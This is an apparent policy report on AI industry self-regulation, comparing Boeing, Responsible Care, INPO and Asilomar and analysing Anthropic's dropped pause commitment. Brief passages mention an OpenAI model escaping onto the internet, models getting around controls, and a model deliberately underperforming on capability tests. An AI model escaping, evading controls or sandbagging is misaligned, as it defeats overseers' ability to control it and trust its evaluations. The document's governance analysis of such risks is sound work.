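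Amodei defends Anthropic's approach as a "Race to the Top", in which the company adopts a safety practice, some job candidates choose Anthropic because of it, and competitors copy the practice to avoid losing talent. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He also admits that staying ahead gives a company more influence over its competitors but speeds up the whole field.

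Adopting a practice before asking for a law that requires it is some evidence of sincerity, because the practice costs money and the law may never pass. But early adoption also reduces what the law would cost Anthropic. If Anthropic already spends $50 million a year on embedded evaluators, a law requiring them would add nothing to its costs, while a competitor without them would have to start spending $50 million a year. A company that believed in the practice could therefore behave exactly like one that wanted to burden its competitors.

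The proposed speed limits are a better test because they would add constraints that Anthropic doesn't already face. The November plan would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would constrain whichever company was ahead, which Karpf thinks is Anthropic. But if the rule also slowed the companies behind, the leader might keep its lead with less effort.

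Dean Ball, an advocate of private governance, defends the industry more broadly by arguing that large technology firms have seldom lobbied for barriers against their rivals. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg is a partial exception. In 2021 he suggested that internet platforms should lose some legal protection unless they had adequate systems for removing unlawful content. Large platforms already had such systems, although Zuckerberg said the requirements could be lighter for smaller ones.

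If Ball is right, companies like these rarely do what Sacks alleges, so his accusation is less likely to be true. But Ball's point doesn't address corrosive capture. Meta's lobbying budget and Leading the Future's fundraising suggest that opponents of strict rules have at least as much money as supporters.

### What the evidence proves

To establish regulatory capture, Carpenter and Moss would require a clear account of the public interest, a policy that moved away from it and towards industry, and proof that the industry intended and helped cause the change. Sacks's accusation fails the second requirement. Anthropic has tried to influence federal law and may be seeking favourable rules, but Congress hasn't adopted its framework and the administration has rejected much of what it wanted. According to Quartz, an executive order that Trump signed in June provided only for voluntary government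 access to models before release, and the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after an earlier dispute.

The Accord is a more plausible case of corrosive capture. The public plausibly needs someone other than the developer to judge whether the developer's controls are good enough, and the Accord doesn't provide for this. But it replaced no binding federal rule, so it could have shifted policy only by preventing laws that Congress might otherwise have passed. It is also unclear whether industry influence caused any such shift, since Trump already opposed new safety rules and at least one signatory publicly wanted much more than the Accord contained. Proving capture would require evidence such as an early draft that let the government choose auditors, along with a company's request to remove that clause.

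State laws provide better evidence because outsiders can compare the drafts. In 2024, Anthropic asked California legislators to amend SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, by dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators largely made both changes in the next version. That satisfies most of the third requirement, since a company asked for changes and got them. But legislators may have agreed with Anthropic's arguments, and no weaker law resulted because the governor vetoed the bill.

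New York's RAISE Act comes closest to meeting the full standard. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. TechCrunch reported that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed weakening it after tech industry lobbying. She signed it that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's disclosure law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

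The policy clearly moved towards what the industry wanted, and the industry had lobbied for the change, but it is uncertain how much the lobbying mattered. Hochul could also have wanted New York's rules to match California's, or to make them less vulnerable to federal preemption. Some people sincerely thought the ban on unreasonable risk was too vague to enforce, so it is also disputed whether the change was against the public interest. There are good grounds for suspecting corrosive capture, but proving it would require records of what companies told the governor's office and how her staff responded.

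The standards that the Accord's signatories have agreed to develop could provide clearer evidence. If the companies publish successive drafts and identify who requested each change, outsiders will be able to see whether a requirement became weaker and at whose request, instead of having to guess again from the final text alone.

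## Four industries that ran their own oversight

The White House Accord leaves frontier developers to design their own controls and arrange their own audits. Aircraft makers, chemical companies, nuclear power operators and molecular biologists have had some of the same freedom for long enough to show results. In each case it matters who defined adequate oversight, who did the checking, what happened, and what changed afterwards.

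### Boeing and delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the safety standards for new aircraft and can refuse to certify one. It has never employed enough engineers to check a whole airliner, so for decades it has authorised private engineers, often the manufacturer's own employees, to do some of the checking on its behalf. The FAA used to pick these engineers individually, but rules it adopted in 2005 let it authorise a company to choose which of its employees would represent the FAA. Under these rules, Boeing chose many of the people who decided whether its aircraft met the FAA's standards.

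By the late 2010s, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Boeing's managers controlled the representatives' pay and promotions. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% said they were worried about the consequences of reporting it. As insiders working for an outside body, they were in almost the opposite position to an embedded evaluator.

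The 737 MAX updated an older Boeing design. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and a faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which came to $150 million on Southwest's first order.

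According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed 13 minutes after takeoff and killed all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157. MCAS had pushed the nose down in both crashes after receiving false sensor readings.

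After an 18-month investigation, the majority staff of the US House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). According to AirInsight, the committee concluded that the FAA's oversight structure created "inherent conflicts of interest" and that several Boeing representatives had failed to tell the FAA important information. Business Jet Traveler reports that one of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and that Boeing did not change the design adequately.

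Boeing also withheld test results from the FAA. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the situation catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee thought it inexcusable that Boeing had withheld this result, but conceded that no rule had required Boeing to share it.

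Delegation was only part of the problem. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports the committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Even if every representative had been a government employee, those managers could still have overruled them. Congress had also contributed. A law enacted on October 5, 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, pressed the FAA to delegate more of its work.

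Delegation also has defenders. An advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was sound overall. When the Lion Air plane crashed, American airlines had gone more than nine years without a major crash, and delegated engineers had checked much of their fleet. This record suggests that delegation can work for well-understood parts, but it is weaker evidence that delegation works for a new system whose dangers only the manufacturer can discover.

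After the crashes, regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States, and Boeing lost billions of dollars, according to *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020). In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company representative individually and give representatives access to an FAA adviser. It can't delegate work on certain new safety-critical features until it has reviewed them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the controls without the pilot, and they face fines for interfering with their representatives. However, the representatives still work for the manufacturer.

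An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made its representatives more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against them, for example through their pay. A month earlier, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the plane without four bolts. The FAA had by then taken back the job of inspecting each new MAX before delivery, so government inspectors can miss defects too.

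In September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing do some of these final inspections again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The alternation could work like the back-checks on Gujarat's pollution auditors. If FAA inspectors kept finding more defects in their weeks than Boeing found in its own, that would be evidence that Boeing was too lenient.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada. The association's members ratified it in October 1989, and every member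 company had to take part.

The industry defined adequate oversight for itself. The programme had ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices, but no limits on pollution. For example, a company needed a plan for reducing waste, but it chose its own target. King and Lenox point out that it could comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each year, companies also assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

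King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using ten years of government data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. American law required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the data covered both members and non-members. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

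Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, as were companies that were large, well known or in dirtier branches of the industry. Dirtier companies may have joined because they had the most to learn, or because membership made them look as responsible as everyone else.

The researchers then compared how quickly members and non-members improved between 1990 and 1996. In these estimates, a negative number means that members improved more slowly:

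| Comparison | Companies | Individual plants |
|---|---|---|
| Members against similar non-members | −0.045, significant | −0.021, significant |
| The same company or plant inside and outside the programme | −0.070, not significant | −0.009, not significant |

The typical spread in yearly improvement between companies was about 0.4, so a difference of 0.045 is fairly small. Comparing members with non-members could also be misleading if the two groups differed in ways the data didn't capture, such as members reporting their emissions more honestly. Comparing each company with itself before and after it joined or left avoids much of this problem, but few companies did either during the period, so the estimates are imprecise. King and Lenox sensibly conclude that the programme probably didn't speed up its members' improvement, and are more cautious about whether it slowed them down.

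They also compared total toxic emissions before and after the programme began. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. Responsible Care may have helped its members mainly by directing public pressure towards companies that hadn't joined.

A later study with a different method reached a harsher conclusion. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. However, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents. The estimated reduction was about three accidents a year for every 100 plants by one method and 0.66 by another, so its true size is uncertain.

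These results are compatible. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and damages the whole industry's reputation, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. In terms of the cutoff model, a chemical company bears a much larger share of the harm from an explosion than from pollution, so self-regulation should work better against explosions.

By 2002, much of the programme had become redundant. Laws covered 75% of its original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). The association responded by requiring outside certification. Accredited auditors began checking members in 2005, and every member had to pass an audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. King claims some credit for the reform in the Tuck School of Business's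 *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which cites a federal report on the influence of King and Lenox's study.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no such effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. The auditors were probably checking the wrong thing, though the effect may have been too small or uneven to detect. They certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, so a company with modest goals could pass. The external audits in the White House Accord have the same weakness.

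### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission investigated and recommended that the nuclear industry set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to following stricter government rules. That December, the companies that ran nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

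The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) writes its standards with the industry, and its board, which oversees it, is mostly power company chief executives. INPO's standards add to legal requirements that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces, so the industry decides only how far plants should go beyond the legal minimum. This limits what looks like a serious conflict of interest.

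INPO's inspections are much more demanding than Responsible Care's self-assessments. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. According to the commission, a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years, spending two weeks studying its data and then two weeks at the site. A third of the team were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and a third were employees of other plants who joined for one inspection. Nobody could inspect their own company. INPO paid its staff about as much as the industry did, which reduced the gap in expertise that government inspectors often face.

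INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and revealed every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain the grade to the others on the spot. A plant that got a 5 had to shut down, and INPO last gave a 5 in the late 1980s.

Bad grades also cost nuclear plants money, because the property insurer that the industry jointly owns charges less for sites with good grades. A plant that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and the insurer's board would soon discuss withdrawing the plant's cover. Chemical companies faced no comparable penalty for leaving Responsible Care.

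INPO established its authority at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984, its inspectors reported widespread safety problems, including workers asleep on the job, and the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't fix them. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. When the company submitted a restart plan, INPO criticised the plan and the company's managers so severely that several top executives lost their jobs. INPO supplied much of the expertise and pressure, but it had tried persuasion for over two years before the NRC used its legal power.

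*Hostages of Each Other*, by Rees, is the classic account of INPO's success. The title refers to the industry's belief that another accident at any plant could ruin every company, which gave each company a reason to care how the others behaved. The book draws on well over 100 interviews, which makes it good evidence of how peer pressure worked. It is weaker evidence of how much INPO reduced the chance of a disaster, since the people Rees interviewed couldn't observe that directly. King and Lenox note that Rees also saw an important role for the NRC, calling it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

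The industry's performance improved greatly. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and one measure of radiation incidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. But every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period.

The absence of another meltdown can't show whether INPO made the difference, because a clean record could easily have happened with or without it. About 100 reactors running for 45 years makes 4,500 reactor-years. If the chance of a meltdown were 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, there would be a 41% chance of getting through that period without one. If INPO had halved the risk, the chance would be 64%. Emergency shutdowns are more common, so they give better evidence of INPO's effect.

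INPO also had the advantage that safety and profit mostly went together. An INPO executive says in Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million for 104 reactors, or a little under $1 million each. If INPO prevented one shutdown per reactor every ten years, it roughly paid for itself before counting any benefit to the public.

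Critics mostly object to INPO's secrecy. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has also questioned the rigour of some inspections and whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an investigation by Congress's audit office, found about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In 1982, the NRC had also reduced one type of inspection, from ten the year before to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar work.

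GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But Public Citizen, a consumer group, compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's assessments of the same plants and concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems INPO had raised, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*.

INPO told GAO that if its reports were public, plants would be less candid and would aim to avoid criticism rather than to excel. This is plausible, and the reports aren't completely secret. NRC inspectors can read them, and in the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026, INPO says it makes sure the NRC hears about any violation of federal rules that a plant hasn't reported. But the public has to trust the NRC to act on what it learns, and the NRC hasn't always acted quickly. In 2001, NRC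 inspectors feared corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an order to shut it down. Senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. When workers checked the reactor months later, they found a hole the size of a football in its steel vessel. INPO's inspections hadn't caught the problem.

INPO's position is now less secure. Camacho reports that several startups building new kinds of reactor are reluctant to join. Of nine companies in a government programme to build them quickly, only one took part in INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. The startups have not seen the benefits that existing operators have, and some doubt that a system designed for large reactors suits small ones. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, which its chair has justified partly by citing the industry's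 strong safety culture. If that culture depends on a strict regulator, inspecting less often would weaken it.

### Asilomar and the Cambridge board

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that caused tumours in animals into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

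In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses. No law required this, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

The scientists then decided for themselves which precautions were adequate. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with a few lawyers and some journalists. They agreed to restart most of the work, with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The most dangerous ones would have to wait. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained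 afterwards that scientists had been making public policy in private.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Universities set up committees to check their own laboratories, and the NIH could withdraw a researcher's funding for breaking the rules. It used this power against Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, who in 1980 treated two patients with recombinant DNA without the required approval. This system had two obvious flaws. The guidelines didn't bind private companies, and the NIH was regulating research it also promoted, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had done with reactors.

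That summer, Harvard planned a new laboratory for moderately risky experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hold off on such work for three months. The council also appointed a review board of local residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. The members included a nurse, a doctor, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business.

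The Cambridge board is unusually relevant to frontier AI because it judged whether an oversight regime was adequate. The council wanted to know whether the NIH guidelines were enough to protect the city. The members spent over 100 hours on this and heard scientists on both sides argue and answer questions. In January 1977, they unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead, but with more safeguards than the NIH required, such as health monitoring for laboratory workers and a city committee to oversee the work. The council made these recommendations law the next month and applied them to private companies too.

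Many scientists had feared that ordinary residents would panic and ban the research. The board's verdict suggests that people without technical training can judge an oversight regime sensibly if they have enough time and can hear experts disagree. Cambridge later became a major world centre of biotechnology, so the stricter rules evidently didn't drive the industry away.

The NIH added more outsiders to its advisory committee in 1978 and relaxed its guidelines several times as evidence of safety accumulated. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from a recombinant organism that escaped a laboratory.

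The experiments may have been safer than Berg feared, in which case any rules would have appeared to work, so this may not be the success for self-regulation that it is usually called. Pausing was also fairly cheap, because the voluntary moratorium lasted seven months and most of the scientists worked at universities and had no investors to satisfy. They did have careers and prizes at stake, and Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique four months after the letter appeared. But the sums were tiny compared with what a frontier developer would lose in seven months.

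### The four cases compared

Industries seem more likely to oversee themselves well when one company's failure hurts the others, the industry can force out bad performers, an outside regulator can step in, and failures are easy to see.

| | Boeing | Responsible Care | INPO | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Weak: rivals could gain from Boeing's failures | Partial: shared reputation, but about 1,500 companies | Strong: one accident threatened every plant | Fairly strong: an accident could have brought a ban |
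| Exit of bad performers | Hard: airlines had few alternatives to Boeing | Possible on paper, but no expulsions | Yes: loss of insurance, and executives lost their jobs | Yes: loss of federal grants |
| Outside regulator with power | Yes, but it relied on Boeing's staff | Yes for pollution laws, but not for the programme's codes | Yes: the NRC could close a plant | Partial: the NIH for its grantees, and the city in Cambridge |
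| Visible failure | Only after the crashes | Yes: public data on emissions | Mostly: shutdowns were public, but grades were secret | Uncertain: an infection might have been hard to trace |
| Apparent result | Poor | Poor on pollution, better on accidents | Good | No known harm |

The FAA had power over Boeing, but that wasn't enough because it lacked the information it needed. In the chemical industry, the public could look up a plant's emissions, but Responsible Care did not penalise the companies that produced them. INPO had inspectors who could find problems and a regulator that could act on them, and it probably needed both.

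### Which conditions AI developers meet

A catastrophe caused by one frontier developer's model could bring strict laws for all frontier developers, which gives them a reason to agree on standards. But they compete much harder than nuclear operators did in 1979, when most American power companies had a local monopoly and didn't lose customers to one another if a reactor shut down. When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, its rivals could have used the time to get ahead.

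Competition would also make peer inspections difficult. A nuclear engineer could visit another company's plant without learning much that threatened its business, but an Anthropic researcher who inspected Google's training methods might learn how to copy them. The Deepwater Horizon commission raised similar concerns about oil companies, which use more varied and secret technology than nuclear operators and would also worry about breaking competition law. Anthropic has already refused to let rivals see most of METR's best evidence, so it seems very unlikely to invite their employees in for a two-week inspection.

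Developers can't force out a bad performer. The White House Accord has no procedure for expelling a company, and an expelled company could go on training and selling models. An agreement would need the support of those whose refusal to do business with a company would hurt it, such as insurers, cloud providers or large customers. INPO's insurer had that kind of influence partly because the industry owned it and nuclear plants had few other sources of insurance.

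The United States mostly lacks an outside regulator with power over frontier AI developers. No agency there can routinely block a frontier model or close a laboratory that fails an inspection. The European Commission has more power, but its officials don't inspect developers the way INPO inspects nuclear plants. The NRC backed INPO's oversight, which matters if developers cite INPO as a model for voluntary oversight.

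Some AI failures are visible, such as the OpenAI model's escape onto the internet. But a model that deliberately performs badly on a dangerous-capability test might leave no sign of it, and developers control most of the evidence about the failures they do notice. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because chemical plants had to publish comparable figures every year. The law could likewise make some AI failures easier to see by requiring frontier developers to report how often their models got around controls, how long staff took to respond, and how many agents ran without monitoring. Developers might undercount, as chemical plants could, but outsiders would have figures to compare and question.

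AI developers have an advantage over the chemical industry because there are so few of them. INPO has 22 members, and there are only five or six frontier developers. A small group can notice when one member isn't doing its share. However, INPO's difficulty with startups suggests that such a group can lose influence over its members when newcomers join who don't remember the accident that led to its creation. AI developers have not yet had such an accident, and Responsible Care, INPO and Boeing's reforms all followed disasters. Only the biologists acted before anyone had been hurt.

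### How little four cases can prove

A pattern across four cases can easily arise by chance. Suppose INPO and recombinant DNA count as successes, and Boeing and Responsible Care as failures. A condition unrelated to success, present or absent in each case by coin toss, would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching the results perfectly. If someone considered four such conditions as possible explanations, there would be a 23% chance that at least one matched. With ten, the chance would be 48%.

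The cases also differ in too many ways to separate the causes. INPO had a shared fate, a strong regulator, skilled inspectors, few members, little competition and a direct financial reason to avoid shutdowns. Any of these could explain much of its success, or it might have needed several together. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) emphasises that companies may free-ride when a failure harms the whole industry. So a shared fate can weaken self-regulation as well as support it, depending on whether members can see and punish one another's shirking.

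The choice of cases adds to the uncertainty, because these four are well known for dramatic events and quieter examples might show a different pattern. Whether each case was a success or a failure is also debatable. Responsible Care seems to have failed on pollution but possibly succeeded on accidents. Asilomar may count as a success, but the danger it was meant to control may not have existed.

Evidence from within one industry can be much stronger than comparisons between industries. The studies of Responsible Care cover thousands of plants inside and outside the programme, so they give fairly good reason to doubt that codes without penalties reduce pollution. Nobody has similar evidence about the effect of adding a strict regulator, because no industry has had half its companies strictly regulated and the other half left to police themselves.

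## Binding the developer before the stakes rise

Members of Responsible Care promised to improve but faced no penalty if they didn't. A frontier developer could try to do better by limiting its own later choices while it still has little to lose by doing so. For example, it could promise not to use a model above a certain capability level until oversight was adequate. The hard part is making the promise hold once the developer has a lot to lose by keeping it.

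### Why a sincere promise may not last

In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a plan can be the best option when it is made but not when it is due to be carried out, even if nothing unexpected happens in between. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams to protect houses there. But once the houses exist, dams are worth building. People foresee this and build anyway. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

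Suppose a young developer considers promising to pause if its safeguards ever fall short. The promise would bring it $2 billion of benefits, because careful researchers would want to work there and customers would trust it. There is a 10% chance that it will later have to pause, at a cost of $10 billion, so keeping the promise costs $1 billion on average. The developer can sincerely conclude that it should make the promise and keep it. But if the time comes to pause, it already has the $2 billion. If the embarrassment of breaking its word would cost only $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for pausing, it breaks the promise.

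Outsiders who foresee this won't give the developer the $2 billion. A $12 billion penalty for breaking the promise would give them reason to believe it, and would leave the developer $1 billion better off on average. Thomas Schelling, who wrote about commitment in bargaining and war, similarly argued that a company can make promises others will rely on if they can sue it.

The penalty also has to rise with the cost of pausing. If the company grows until a pause would cost $40 billion, a $12 billion penalty no longer deters it.

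### What a working precommitment needs

The social theorist Jon Elster took his example of self-binding from Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast, block their own ears with wax and ignore any order to release him. The arrangement had four parts that a developer's promise also needs:

1. A trigger. The crew could easily tell when the ship was near the Sirens.
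2. An adjudicator other than the promisor. The crew decided when to untie Ulysses, and since they couldn't hear the song, they didn't share his temptation.
3. A cost of breach. Ulysses couldn't break the ropes. A company can nearly always break its word, so doing so has to cost more than keeping it.
4. An amendment rule. Ulysses could change the plan before the song started or after it ended, but not during it.

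Elster later became more cautious about applying this story to constitutions, because the people who write them often want to bind others more than themselves. The same is true of company founders. A clause that outlasts them mainly binds successors who never agreed to it and may know more than the founders did.

### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

The first RSP, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards for increasingly capable models. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. According to GovAI, the company described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

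The promise always had an exception. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was close to causing a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version made the exception much broader. If another developer was on track to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would then press the US government to act. From that point, the promise depended on what rivals did. Anthropic put the exception in a footnote, and many readers thought the commitment was firm.

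The policy therefore had a trigger, and breaching it would have done some harm to Anthropic's reputation, but the company judged whether the trigger or the exception applied, and its board could amend the text. One amendment loosened the requirements for Anthropic's third level of security about a week before the company announced that this level was in force for a new model. According to Anthropic's changelog, from May 14, 2025, the level no longer had to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, rather than from the few employees able to steal one, and that may well be right.

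Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic kept an unconditional promise to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It moved stricter measures, including security against state hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable and does not treat as hard commitments.

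GovAI points out that the rewrite reversed Anthropic's default. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards unless its rivals lacked them, and now it promises weaker ones unless its rivals adopt strong ones or it has a clear lead. The two policies would often lead to the same safeguards if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing. When it doesn't know, only the old policy called for strong safeguards.

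### The case for dropping it, and the case against

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the simplest reason when he told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave several more reasons. He thinks some rivals would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and that the evidence of danger would probably be too ambiguous to persuade governments to act. Anthropic turned on its third level of protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused on such uncertain evidence might seem to have raised a false alarm.

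Karnofsky also argued that Anthropic could not realistically keep its next set of promises. Its leaders thought its models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years, but protecting the models from the best state hackers in that time would have required a pause, possibly of years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could also have been extremely damaging to the company, so he felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

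This is unusually direct evidence, from inside a developer, that people feel pressure on their judgement when they have a stake in the answer. But it supports having someone else make the judgement at least as well as it supports removing the consequence. If an outsider had decided whether a model had crossed the threshold, pressure on Anthropic's staff would have mattered much less.

GovAI considered three options: Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. It preferred the last, because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. GovAI's first reaction had been fairly negative, and it still thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. It also worries that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will loosen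 theirs in the same way without adopting the new reports. A fourth option would have been to keep the exception but let someone else decide when it applied.

Many critics were angrier. Some said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy bound the company in advance, and that people had chosen jobs on that basis. They argued that a commitment the company can change at any time is only a statement of its current intentions. Others noted how much Anthropic's leaders stood to gain from selling shares. Karnofsky accepts significant responsibility for the change and says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He also replies that the revision took about a year of hard work, so Anthropic can't change the policy at will. The difficulty of revising the policy gives some protection against hasty amendments, but it doesn't prevent a change that the leadership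 has wanted for a year.

Karnofsky's best evidence that loosely enforced promises can work is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks. He believes the old policy got many busy teams to cooperate on protections the company would not otherwise have achieved. The target was difficult but possible, and missing it would have been embarrassing. A promise like this seems useful for getting a company to do work it has the resources to do, but it is much less reliable for getting a company to give up its lead.

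### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with three promises that apply only in certain competitive situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What Anthropic must first conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | It has a "highly capable" model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no rival soon will |
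| All relevant rivals have strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and delay as needed until it does | Strong evidence shows that every rival at this level can make such an argument |
| One rival has a better safeguard | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Strong evidence shows that the safeguard is much better and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost |

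Anthropic judges every condition in the table, and no outsider has to confirm its answers. It also decides when the promise about being ahead ends, because that promise lasts until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The company admits that it often won't have the information to tell which situation it is in. Rivals keep their unreleased models secret, as Anthropic does. The forecasts Anthropic redacted from METR's November report are the kind of evidence OpenAI would need to work out whether Anthropic was ahead.

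The promises also leave a large gap. Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race with one careless company, because it is then not clearly ahead and not all its rivals have strong safeguards. Suppose it has four relevant rivals, and for each there is an independent 80% chance of strong evidence that the rival's safeguards are good enough. The chance of having that evidence for all four is only 41%.

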